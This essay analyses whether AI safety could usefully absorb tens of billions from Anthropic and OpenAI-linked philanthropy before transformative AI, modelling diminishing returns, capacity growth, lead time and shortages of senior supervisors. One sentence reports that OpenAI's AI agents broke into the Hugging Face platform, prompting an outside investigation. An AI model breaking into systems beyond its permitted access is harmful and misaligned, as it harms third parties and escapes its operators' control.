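# Can AI safety absorb large sums quickly if transformative AI arrives soon?

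## What absorptive capacity means and how much money is coming

Absorptive capacity is the most money a field can turn into useful work per year before the return on a further dollar falls below the funding bar. The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. The size of this capacity now matters in practice for AI safety because the founders and staff of the AI company Anthropic, together with the foundation behind its rival OpenAI, hold several hundred billion dollars that they say they intend for public benefit. If tens of billions of this became available in 2027, and transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) were three years away, how much could become useful work in time?

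A three-year horizon is one version of short timelines, the view that transformative AI will arrive within about five years. Many informed people reject that view. Short timelines change what counts as success for a funder, because a research result that appears in year six comes too late for a system that a company built in year three. "Useful work" therefore means research, policy or other output that lowers the risk from AI and arrives in time to matter. AI safety could probably absorb almost any sum over thirty years by training a generation of researchers first, but over three years it has to rely mostly on people who already have the skills and on organisations that already exist or that someone could start within months.

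AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Technical researchers look for training methods that make models behave as intended, study what goes on inside them, and test them for dangerous abilities. Others do policy work on standards, audits and law. AI companies employ many of the researchers and pay them out of their own budgets, and universities and a few government institutes employ others. The rest work at nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates models for dangerous abilities, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and Redwood Research.

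These nonprofits depend largely on philanthropy, and one funder dominates. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has acknowledged that it provides a concentrated share of AI safety funding, according to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project advise other donors who want to fund the field. A windfall from AI wealth would mostly fund safety work outside the AI companies rather than the teams inside them.

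### From a pledge to a result

Six things have to happen before a donor's promise lowers any risk. The donor has to pledge the money, and their wealth has to become liquid, usually because they can now sell or transfer shares. Someone then has to commit a sum to a particular grantee, often over several years, and the grantee has to spend it on staff, computing and other costs. That spending has to buy the time of people who can do the work, and those people have to produce results. People use "absorbed" for nearly all of these steps, although the amounts can be very different at each.

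Money can also stop between two steps, for example in a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives up the money and takes the tax deduction immediately, then recommends grants from the account later, with no deadline. The money therefore counts as charitable giving before any charity has used it to hire anyone. At a July 2026 event, written up in Asterisk magazine as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that the OpenAI Foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of the year and could legally meet the pledge by paying much of it into such a fund. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, replied that the foundation would probably consider this off limits.

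Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Suppose a grant of that size runs for three years, and one full-time equivalent (one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among part-time staff) costs $300,000 a year including overheads. Both the term and the cost are made up for illustration. On the day of signing, the funder has committed $36 million. A year later the grantee, still hiring, might have spent $8 million, which bought about 27 person-years. The accounts can't show how much useful work those person-years produced.

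After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Almost anyone would consider that useful work, and Redwood could presumably take it on at short notice only because its staff were already in place. A new organisation with the same $36 million could not have done so.

For a funder with short timelines, timing matters as much as the amount. An Anthropic employee might first be able to sell shares in spring 2027, spend six months deciding where to give, and pick a nonprofit that needs another six months to recruit. The new staff would start in spring 2028. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029, they would have a little more than a year and a half to produce something people can use, even with no training period and no false starts. Lead time is the calendar time between receiving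 money and producing useful work. In this example, the delay before the nonprofit receives any money is about as long as the recruiting that follows.

Nearly everything of value in AI safety depends on what particular people do after the money arrives. By contrast, GiveDirectly, which Reich recommended as a baseline for undecided donors, sends cash to poor households, and the payment itself is most of the benefit.

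### Capacity, room for more funding, and need

Charity evaluators often speak of an organisation's room for more funding, meaning how much more money it could use above the funding bar. Adding up this room across all AI safety organisations can overstate or understate the field's absorptive capacity. If two organisations could each use another $3 million, and both plan to do so by hiring the same ten researchers, their combined room is $6 million on paper, but the field can absorb only $3 million. The sum can also be too low, because it leaves out organisations that someone might found if the money were available.

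Need is different from either. One can believe that the world ought to devote $50 billion a year to AI safety and also that the field could use only a small fraction of that well next year. A large need is a reason to raise capacity, but it doesn't raise capacity by itself.

Any dollar estimate of a field's capacity also assumes a minimum quality for grants. A funder who lowers that bar will find more work to pay for, so two people can agree on all the facts about the field and still disagree about how much it can absorb.

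(The term has other lives. Aid economists use it for the amount of aid a country can take in before the returns fall away, which is close to the sense here. In management research it means a firm's ability to recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge, after a 1990 paper by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal.)

### The Anthropic and OpenAI pools

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The valuation depends on which share price is used. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives an offer price of $83 a share, an opening trade at $111.50 and a close of $88.30 on 20 November, with 13.4 billion shares outstanding. The company was therefore worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, $1.5 trillion at the opening trade and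 $1.2 trillion at that close. Including stock options and similar claims would raise all three figures.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. AsiaOne values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the IPO price. They were worth about $150 billion at the opening trade and about $119 billion on 20 November. The drop of about $31 billion between those last two figures is more than three times what Coefficient Giving directed to all its causes between 2014 and late 2026. In March, Transformer had valued the pledge at $37.8 billion, when private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

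Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), dated 18 October, announced a separate pool of company money, a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Eight days later, Anthropic wrote in the registration statement for its listing that it had contributed the 846.8 million shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a small website's close comparison of the two documents, found no mention of a vote in the filing. At the offer price, the shares are worth about $70 billion.

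Little of this fund should count as AI safety money. Anthropic explained that it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company because that work also has commercial value, and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. Its main example was help for workers whom AI displaces. It also ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, which closes off one route for policy work. The board decides who gets what until it approves a governance structure. These terms allow grants to AI safety nonprofits but don't require any.

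About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme under which they pledge equity and the company matches it. For early hires the match was three to one (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Anthropic says the new fund, the co-founders' pledge, the employees' pledges and the match together make up roughly 20% of its shares, but it gives no breakdown. The fund is 5%, and the co-founders' pledge works out at about 8% once options and similar claims are counted. That leaves about 7% for the employees and the match, or something like $100 billion at the offer price. This estimate could easily be off by tens of billions because the 20% total is rounded.

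The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds 26% of the company. In May 2026 a widely read estimate put that stake at about $220 billion, assuming OpenAI was worth $850 billion. In October Olson put it at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion, though this figure may rest on an older valuation. Berger expects the foundation to become a private foundation in time. American law would then require it to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which would be $11 billion on the May estimate or $6.5 billion on Olson's. The foundation has promised $1 billion for 2026.

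### The estimate of $37 billion a year

The May estimate comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), posted on 19 May by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff added up about $220 billion at the OpenAI Foundation, about $90 billion from Anthropic's co-founders (80% of a 13% stake in a company then worth $900 billion), and about $60 billion that Anthropic's employees had set aside or would set aside. Ransohoff assumed that the donors would want to spend 10% of this $370 billion total a year, which gives $37 billion a year.

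The 10% annual payout rate is the weakest assumption. Ransohoff chose it because foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. If valuations doubled and donors aimed for 15%, the yearly figure would approach $100 billion. Ransohoff called all of this intended spending and described the calculations as napkin maths.

Prices have moved since, and the Public Benefit Fund did not exist in May. Redoing the addition with Anthropic's offer price gives a somewhat larger total:

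| Pool | May 2026 estimate | At Anthropic's offer price, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn | $130–220bn |
| Anthropic co-founders | $90bn | $112bn |
| Anthropic employees and match | $60bn | roughly $100bn |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | not yet announced | $70bn |
| Total | $370bn | roughly $410–500bn |
| 10% a year | $37bn | $41–50bn |

The update changes little, and $37 billion remains a reasonable round figure for intended giving. At the July event, Berger thought the order of magnitude was about right, with perhaps $400 billion in assets, and called 10% a year "not a crazy assumption". Berger also warned that a single figure greatly understates the range of outcomes, which depend on the valuations of two volatile companies. By September Berger was telling interviewers to expect about $40 billion a year, and newspapers and research institutes now quote one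 figure or the other. The two should not count as separate evidence, because Berger had used Ransohoff's essay as the starting point in July. Nobody seems to have published a more careful model.

An extra $37 billion would be manageable for American charity as a whole, adding about 6% to the roughly $600 billion that donors in the United States give each year. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) used the same total to argue that the country's 1.8 million nonprofits can deploy the new wealth without any new infrastructure. Ransohoff agrees that the sector could take in another $50 billion without much trouble, and doubts only that it contains $50 billion of projects these particular donors would find compelling. Neither argument applies to AI safety, because the field has few organisations and most of the 1.8 million nonprofits have no relevant staff.

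### How much of it could reach AI safety

Donors may not keep their pledges. Two of Anthropic's co-founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate at least 10% of one's income, but Transformer notes that it has no legal force. Fortune reported in March 2026 that fewer than ten billionaires had kept a promise to give away their fortunes. Reich observed that giving rates among the wealthy have stayed at 1% or 1.5% a year through earlier waves of new wealth. At those rates, Ransohoff's $370 billion would yield $3.7–5.6 billion a year instead of $37 billion. I think this forecast is too pessimistic, if only because the rates seem to describe all of a rich person's wealth, while the $370 billion is money that its owners have already earmarked for giving.

 

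The opposite error is also possible. Donors who expect transformative AI soon have a reason to spend faster than any earlier group of rich people, and Reich acknowledged that they might.

Timing further reduces the money available soon, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. According to MarketWatch, up to 315 million shares held by staff, former staff, officers and non-founder directors could trade on the first day, about 1.3 billion more become eligible for sale in four steps between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion follow once the company reports its 2026 results. Further releases run through the year after that. Some employees already had cash from a tender offer in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Still, most of the employees' money cannot reach grantees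 before the second quarter of 2027, and heavy selling may lower the share price in the meantime.

The largest unknown is what share of the money will go to AI safety. Advocates for global health, animal welfare and the relief of extreme poverty are courting the same donors. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has published a series of proposals, *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), including some on vaccination and maternal health. Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety but gives no figure. Berger also expects well under half of the new donors' money to follow the advice of established funders such as Coefficient Giving.

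Some AI safety organisations will also turn the money down. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, because its assessments must be impartial and be seen as impartial. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. The organisations that scrutinise Anthropic and OpenAI most closely have the strongest reason to refuse, so part of the field will not absorb some of the incoming money.

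With no good evidence on the share, the sensible thing is to work out several. The last two columns below reuse the $36 million grant and the assumed cost of $300,000 per full-time equivalent:

| Share of $37bn going to AI safety | Per year | Grants of $36m | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.85bn | about 50 | about 6,200 |
| 10% | $3.7bn | about 100 | about 12,300 |
| 30% | $11.1bn | about 310 | 37,000 |

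Even the 5% case is nearly twice Coefficient Giving's annual budget for all its causes, which Ransohoff puts at about $1 billion. If donors gave at Reich's historical rates, 5% would be only $185–280 million. Heavy spending on computing would reduce the number of people needed to absorb a given sum, though people would still have to design the experiments.

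## Why the same sum buys less when it must be spent quickly

A budget of $10 billion would probably do less for AI safety if funders had to spend it within one year than if they had five. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, called this kind of loss "time compression diseconomies". In their main example, corporate research, a company that spends its budget at a steady rate builds up more know-how than one that spends the same budget in half the time. They make the same point about business students, who may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year one even if the school doubles every input except time.

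The same sum buys less when spent quickly because of the ordinary law of diminishing returns, with time as the fixed input. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) traces the extra cost to productivity, cycle time and absorption constraints. Something close to each applies to AI safety: an extra dollar in a given year buys less than the one before it, work takes time to finish, and the field can only grow so fast. All figures in the worked examples below are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured the key quantities for AI safety.

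### Diminishing returns to the rate of spending

Suppose that the useful work a field produces in a year equals that year's spending raised to a power η (eta). Spending is in billions of dollars, and one unit of work is what $1 billion produces in one year. If η were 1, doubling the spending would double the work. If η is 0.5, the work is the square root of the spending, so twice the work takes four times the money.

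η is an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If η is 0.5, 1% more money buys roughly 0.5% more work.

Now take a budget B and spread it evenly over T years. Spending each year is B/T, so output each year is (B/T)^η. Over T years that gives:

Total output = T × (B/T)^η = T^(1−η) × B^η

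With a budget of $10 billion and η = 0.5, one year yields √10, or 3.2 units. Five years yield √50, or 7.1 units, so the same money buys 2.2 times as much. (The even spread is the best one here. Moving a billion from one year to another would lose more in the first year than it gained in the second.)

The advantage of having more time depends heavily on η:

| η (illustrative) | Output of $10bn over five years, relative to one year | One-year budget that would match the five-year result |
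|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.1 times | $427bn |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | $50bn |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | $20bn |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | $12bn |

A funder in a hurry pays a modest premium at η = 0.9, but at η = 0.3, matching five years of work in one year would take roughly all the money in the Anthropic and OpenAI pools combined. Halving the time requires multiplying yearly spending by 2^(1/η), which is four at η = 0.5 and about ten at η = 0.3.

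*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses the same power function in a model of AI safety funding. Cook guessed an exponent of 0.3 for research, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 0.6, and 0.2 for influence over AI developers. These guesses deserve little weight, because Cook spent only five minutes on some of them.

Software engineering offers a rough check. In the version of COCOMO II, a model for estimating the cost of software projects, that *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) uses, cutting a schedule to 75% of its normal length multiplies total effort by 1.43. The work goes 1.33 times as fast but takes 1.9 times as much effort per month, so η is about 0.45. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), one participant used an exponent of 0.4 on the number of people working in parallel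 and called it about the harshest penalty they had heard of. At 0.4, a workforce 50 times as large produces about as much as one that works five times as fast. The participant believed the number came from studies of software engineering, so it may not be independent of the COCOMO figure.

Growth economists estimate a similar exponent, usually written λ, on research inputs. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled many such estimates. The title refers to the idea that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) summarises the result as fairly strong diminishing returns.

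Most of these numbers describe people or effort, but a funder has only money. If extra spending partly raises salaries, or brings in people less productive than those already there, then η for money is lower than the exponent for effort. For example, if doubling the money buys only 1.6 times as much effective effort (an exponent of 0.68), and effort has an exponent of 0.6, then η is about 0.41 (0.68 × 0.6), and doubling the money raises output by about a third.

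Working faster doesn't always cost more. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, studied 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010 and found that only 12% showed time-compression diseconomies, meaning that finishing sooner would have raised their cost. On average, a company could have saved $6.3 million on a project by finishing a month sooner. Presumably most of the projects were running slower than their cheapest pace. AI safety also has avoidable delays, such as when a good application waits months for a decision, and removing them should cost little. But oil companies can buy or rent most of what they need in large established markets, so the findings apply less to a field whose main input is a few thousand people at most.

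A constant η may also be unrealistic, because it implies that enough money can always double the output, however short the time. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. For example, no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. On this view, existing tools and organisation limit how much research effort can be used at once. If AI safety could use at most $4 billion a year, spending $10 billion in one year would yield 2 units instead of 3.2, while the five-year plan, at $2 billion a year, would still yield 7.1.

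Small projects can instead have increasing returns to annual spending. A safety experiment that needs a $50 million training run can't be done on $10 million a year unless someone saves up. In that range η is above 1, and concentrated spending achieves more. This would be surprising for a whole field spending several billion dollars a year, but it is a good reason not to read the formula as advice to split every grant into equal yearly amounts.

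### Limited growth of capacity

Absorptive capacity depends on the funder's bar, the lowest return they will accept on an extra billion. Under the formula, one more billion at yearly spending s adds roughly η × s^(η−1) units. With η = 0.5, that is 0.5 units at $1 billion a year and 0.25 at $4 billion. A funder whose bar is 0.5 units per billion should stop at $1 billion a year, and one who halves the bar can go up to $4 billion. Raising capacity without lowering the bar requires more researchers, supervisors, grantmakers and organisations, which take years to add.

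Let C be the money the field can use this year at a fixed bar, and g the yearly growth rate of that capacity. Over T years the field can absorb

C + C(1+g) + C(1+g)² + … = C × ((1+g)^T − 1) / g

Suppose C is $1 billion. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving expects to grant about that much for AI work in 2026 from its main funding partner, Good Ventures. This implies a total budget well above the $1 billion a year that Ransohoff stated for all of Coefficient Giving's causes. But the figure covers only one funder's commitments, so it is weak evidence of how much the whole field could spend above a given bar.

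| Capacity in the first year, and growth (illustrative) | Absorbed in two years | In three years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn, growing 50% a year | $2.5bn | $4.8bn | $13.2bn |
| $1bn, doubling each year | $3bn | $7bn | $31bn |
| $1bn, tripling each year | $4bn | $13bn | $121bn |
| $2bn, growing 50% a year | $5bn | $9.5bn | $26.4bn |

Over two years, doubling the starting capacity does more than tripling capacity every year. Over three years tripling does more, and over five it does far more. But five years of tripling is hard to believe, since capacity in the fifth year would be $81 billion, more than twice the expected giving to all causes. In a second model, which tracks a stock of people, skills and trust as well as money, Cook and Corlouer assumed growth of 40% a year, falling towards 20%.

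If 10% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, $7.4 billion would arrive in the first two years. A field that started at $1 billion and grew by 50% a year could use about a third of it at the original bar. Funders could save the rest, but those who expect transformative AI at the end of those two years would have no time left to spend it. Such a field would take until its fifth year to spend even the single budget of $10 billion, while a field that tripled every year would spend it all in its third.

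So someone with short timelines should look first for people who can already do the work. *Industrializing a small field* (2026), a blog post from August, proposes that funders approach whole university research groups and pay them to change direction, instead of waiting for applications. It gives the example of two cryptographers, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Researchers working on how to verify AI agreements have adopted their model of a cheating adversary, but the post's author found no public sign that an AI safety funder had offered the two cryptographers money to do more. A group like theirs already has senior staff, students and working habits, so recruiting such groups would raise C in one step if they agreed and their work on AI turned out to be as good as their earlier work. Neither is certain, and groups new to a subject need time to learn which problems matter.

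The field's growth rate depends on several resources that depend on one another. Dierickx and Cool use the term "interconnectedness" for the way a firm's ability to build up one asset can depend on how much it has of another. Suppose there are initially enough researchers and enough supervisors for $1 billion of work. If the number of researchers doubles every year but the number of supervisors rises by only 30%, then in the fifth year there are enough researchers for $16 billion of work but enough supervisors for only $2.9 billion. The amount of work the field can do will be closer to $2.9 billion, so averaging the two growth rates would badly overstate its capacity.

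Rushing now can also slow growth later. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of research on hurried software projects, describes an organisation that became less able to produce software because, under time pressure, it spent too little time improving its tools and processes. AI safety organisations face a similar choice whenever a senior researcher can either finish a paper or train someone. If transformative AI is two years away, finishing the paper may well be the better use of the time.

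### Lead time

Growth doesn't help if the new capacity arrives too late for its output to be useful. Suppose the lead time is one year, so a year's spending counts only if a full year remains after it. In the two-year case, the second year's spending then yields nothing. A field that starts at $1 billion gets useful work from only that $1 billion, whether it grows by 50%, doubles or triples, so only a higher starting capacity would help.

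With a five-year deadline, the first four years count:

| Growth of capacity from $1bn (illustrative) | Two years: absorbed | Two years: in time to be useful | Five years: absorbed | Five years: in time to be useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | $2.5bn | $1bn | $13.2bn | $8.1bn |
| Doubling | $3bn | $1bn | $31bn | $15bn |
| Tripling | $4bn | $1bn | $121bn | $40bn |

Because of the lead time, money spent in the last year comes too late to help, and the faster the field grows, the larger the share of its spending that falls in that year. Over five years, that share is 38% if spending grows by 50% a year and 67% if it triples each year. The accounts would still look strong in the last year because spending would be at its highest.

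Some work produces results within weeks and some takes many years, so a sharp cut-off is a simplification. The best data on the delay between funding and results come from biomedical research. In *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022) matched payroll records from 72 American university campuses to employees' publications and tracked what happened when a laboratory's grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose. An extra $100,000 led to about 0.8 more papers, and over half of the effect came in the third year after the funding. They compared each laboratory with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between laboratories, but the NIH may still have given more to laboratories that were about to improve anyway.

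AI safety research probably produces results faster than NIH-funded research. Researchers post their results online without waiting for a journal, and few experiments depend on growing cells or recruiting patients. But even with a shorter lag, much of the value can arrive after the deadline. Suppose 10% of the value of a year's spending appears in the same year, 30% in the next and 60% in the year after. If the field can absorb $1 billion in the first year and 50% more each year after that, $2.5 billion spent over two years produces $550 million worth of useful work by the end of the second year, or 22%. Over five years, $13.2 billion of spending produces $6.6 billion worth, or 50%.

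Cook and Corlouer considered an extreme version of this, a final stretch of about six months when everyone knows that transformative AI is close. They guessed an η of only 0.05 for research in that period, which means doubling the money would add less than 4% to the output. Perhaps only a few people inside the leading company would then have the access and skill to do anything useful. They also gave reasons for the opposite view, including that everyone would know much better what kind of system they needed to make safe. Their guess seems right for starting new research, but too low for finishing or applying work that already exists.

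### What money buys at once and what takes time

Dierickx and Cool distinguish flows, which a company can change immediately, from stocks, which it has to build up over time. They compare research to a bathtub in which spending is the water from the tap, know-how is the water level, and a leak is knowledge going out of date. A funder can increase spending in an afternoon, but know-how takes longer to build up.

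Computing is the clearest example of something money buys quickly. Money can also buy contractors, data, software, and more hours from people who already have the skills. Sometimes it only moves these people from one safety project to another, so the field gains just the difference in value between the two projects. Hiring people from other fields adds more, though most will need some training.

Experience, trust and a team that works well together take much longer to build. Dierickx and Cool write that companies can hire general labour, but skills specific to one firm come from learning on the job. A business school with a reputation for teaching cannot buy a reputation for research. Similarly, a new organisation that wants to audit an AI company could rent computers and hire good engineers within months, but the company would still have to trust it with confidential models, and governments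 would have to believe its findings.

Most research money goes to people. When laboratories studied by Sattari and colleagues received more funding, they put about three-quarters of the extra direct spending into staff. The share may be lower in AI safety, where large experiments can use a lot of computing.

Experiments take time even when computing is plentiful. Trammell explains that some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a hypothetical case in which AI systems had multiplied a company's research labour 900-fold. The overall finding was that limited computing for experiments would probably still hold progress back. If AI systems take over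 much of safety research, they could raise capacity faster than training people could, but long experiments and slow government decisions would still cause delays.

Spreading the money out helps less if early work goes out of date, because some of what a patient funder buys loses its value before it is needed. Cook and Corlouer guessed that influence over AI developers fades at 25% a year, so half of it is gone after 2.8 years, while research fades at only 3%. At 25%, the five-year plan for $10 billion leaves 4.6 units at the end instead of 7.1. This still beats the 3.2 units from spending it all in a single year, but by much less. Close to the deadline, relationships with staff at AI companies may therefore be a better purchase than basic research, provided that somebody has already built the initial trust.

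### Combining the three effects

As a field grows, it can take more money before its returns fall, so multiplying separate penalties for diminishing returns and limited capacity would count some of the same loss twice. One simple alternative is to set a year's output equal to C^(1−η) × s^η, where C is that year's capacity and s is spending. Output then doubles if capacity and spending both double, but rises by less if only spending doubles.

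The best plan under this assumption is to spend in proportion to each year's capacity. Total output is then K^(1−η) × B^η, where K is the sum of capacity over all the years whose spending comes early enough to count. This is the earlier formula with usable capacity in place of the number of years. For a budget of $10 billion, η = 0.5, and capacity that starts at $1 billion and grows by 50% a year:

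| Deadline (illustrative) | Output with no lead time | Output with a one-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5.0 units | 3.2 units |
| Three years | 6.9 units | 5.0 units |
| Five years | 11.5 units | 9.0 units |

With the lead time included, $10 billion buys about a third as much useful work in two years as in five. The two-year funder spends the whole budget in the first year, at ten times the field's capacity. The first $1 billion yields one unit of useful work, and the other $9 billion yields 2.2 units, or about 0.24 per billion. A funder who is certain of the deadline and cares only about AI safety should still spend it all, since leftover money is worth nothing to them. Anyone who gives some weight to later dates or other causes would hold a lot of it back.

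These results depend most on η and the growth rate, both of which are unknown. Raising η from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the yield of the two-year plan with a lead time from 35% to about 66% of the five-year plan's yield. The calculation also assumes that capacity grows at the same rate regardless of spending, which is surely false because grants pay for training and new organisations. It leaves out the leak and treats all units of work as interchangeable, although ten moderately useful papers may not replace one method that an AI company adopts.

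### How to estimate the unknown quantities

Past data on research spending will probably not settle η. Erdil and colleagues report that, for several kinds of research, analysts often cannot find any measure of inputs that predicts progress significantly better than assuming the inputs have no effect. In the NIH data, an extra $100,000 is about 28% more money for an average laboratory, and 0.8 papers is about 3% more output, which would put η near 0.1. But the count includes all papers by people who had worked on the laboratory's grants, whoever funded them, so the true response to money could be much larger.

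Looking at the grants a funder only just approves would be more informative. In 2009 an American economic stimulus law unexpectedly increased the NIH's budget, which let it fund projects it would otherwise have turned down. *Project selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2015) compared these with projects from the regular budget and found that the regular ones were better on average, measured by the number of papers per project and the papers' impact. AI safety funders could similarly record how strongly they favoured each grant at the time, then ask outside reviewers two years later to judge the results without seeing the original rankings. If grants just above the bar did nearly as well as the favourites, returns would be falling slowly.

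Experiments are also possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI companies could give teams random amounts of staff and computing, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A funder could ask the heads of AI safety organisations the same questions, though people hoping for a grant have a reason to give optimistic answers. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. This would measure diminishing returns for agents on one well-defined task, but would provide little evidence about policy work or founding organisations.

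Funders can estimate how fast capacity is growing from the yearly change in grantees' spending at a constant standard for grants. If spending doubles while the quality of the weakest grants falls, capacity has grown by less than double. If spending rises slowly while good projects go unfunded, capacity may be growing faster than spending, and money is the constraint. Lead time is easier to measure because grantees know when the money arrived, when the people it paid for started work, and when someone outside the organisation first used the result. Funders could ask for these dates in every final report.

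## The supply of researchers and of people who can supervise them

About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS, a fellowship in which experienced researchers supervise people new to AI safety, and about 120 got offers (MATS, 2026). Yet employers in the field leave posts open for months because they can't find the people they need. If good applicants are plentiful, a funder could get more research by paying for more places and jobs, but if they are scarce, much of the extra money would go into bidding for the same few candidates.

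Both sides are mostly right about their own part of the market. Most applicants are near the start of a research career, while most vacancies are for people who can choose their own problems and soon supervise someone else.

### Many applicants, few junior jobs

AI safety now has around 20 research fellowships. Many last about three months, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. They will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, though the number of separate people will be smaller because some do two or three fellowships in a row. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs a mentoring programme called SPAR, reports 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, though the number of strong applications rose more slowly. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 mentored projects, about 50% more than in the round before.

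Jobs have grown more slowly than applications. In a January 2026 interview for Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who co-runs MATS, cited an estimate that the field grows by 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40–70%. If the field has, say, 3,000 people, 25% growth means 750 new jobs a year, or roughly one for every three fellows, not counting applicants from outside the fellowships.

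AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations in June. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count leaves out the big AI companies and jobs filled through personal contacts, so it is a rough guide at best.

People who get into MATS, the best-known programme, still tend to find work. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Nobody seems to have good figures for the smaller fellowships, but their placement rates are probably lower.

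### Why employers with money leave posts empty

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about who they needed and what stopped them from hiring. The interviewees worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work.

The technical organisations most lacked senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can look after only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organisation can have the money for another hire but nobody to manage them. If a senior researcher can spare eight hours a week for supervision, they can support two beginners who need four hours each, or eight nearly independent people who need one hour each. An employer may therefore reasonably leave a post empty rather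 than hire the wrong beginner.

This explains why the employers hired so selectively. They wanted people who could work alone and contribute immediately. Because a bad hire would take up scarce supervision time, they gave the most weight to the word of a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Fellowships help because a mentor gets to watch someone work. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce little research but would let them screen four or five times as many people.

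Kidd told Cognitive Revolution much the same. Once an organisation reaches a certain size, the main question about a candidate is whether they are good enough to justify the extra management. Kidd said that some managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one on Anthropic's alignment science team may have had 18.

Some vacancies have other causes. Some large organisations that MATS interviewed could have supervised more people but couldn't get approval to hire them. AI companies also prefer their own engineers for the job of building safety methods into products, because outsiders have no way to learn the company's systems.

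MATS acknowledges that the study is a set of impressions. It gives no count of how many interviewees named supervision as their main problem. MATS chose organisations it already knew, one person did all the interviewing and analysis, and the policy findings are based on only a few conversations. MATS also raises money by pointing to the field's need for talent, although the finding that juniors are hard to absorb is inconvenient for an organisation that trains them. The conclusion about supervisors is believable mainly because it fits the job tally and Barnes's account below, and because nearly every small research organisation would have the same problem if it grew quickly.

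The field is also short of research managers, senior operations staff, grantmakers, and policy staff who have worked in government. An advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a programme manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer meet the basic requirements. Training has focused on research, with only about 300 people going through non-research fellowships this year. The shortage affects research too, because a good head of operations can make it possible to hire several more researchers.

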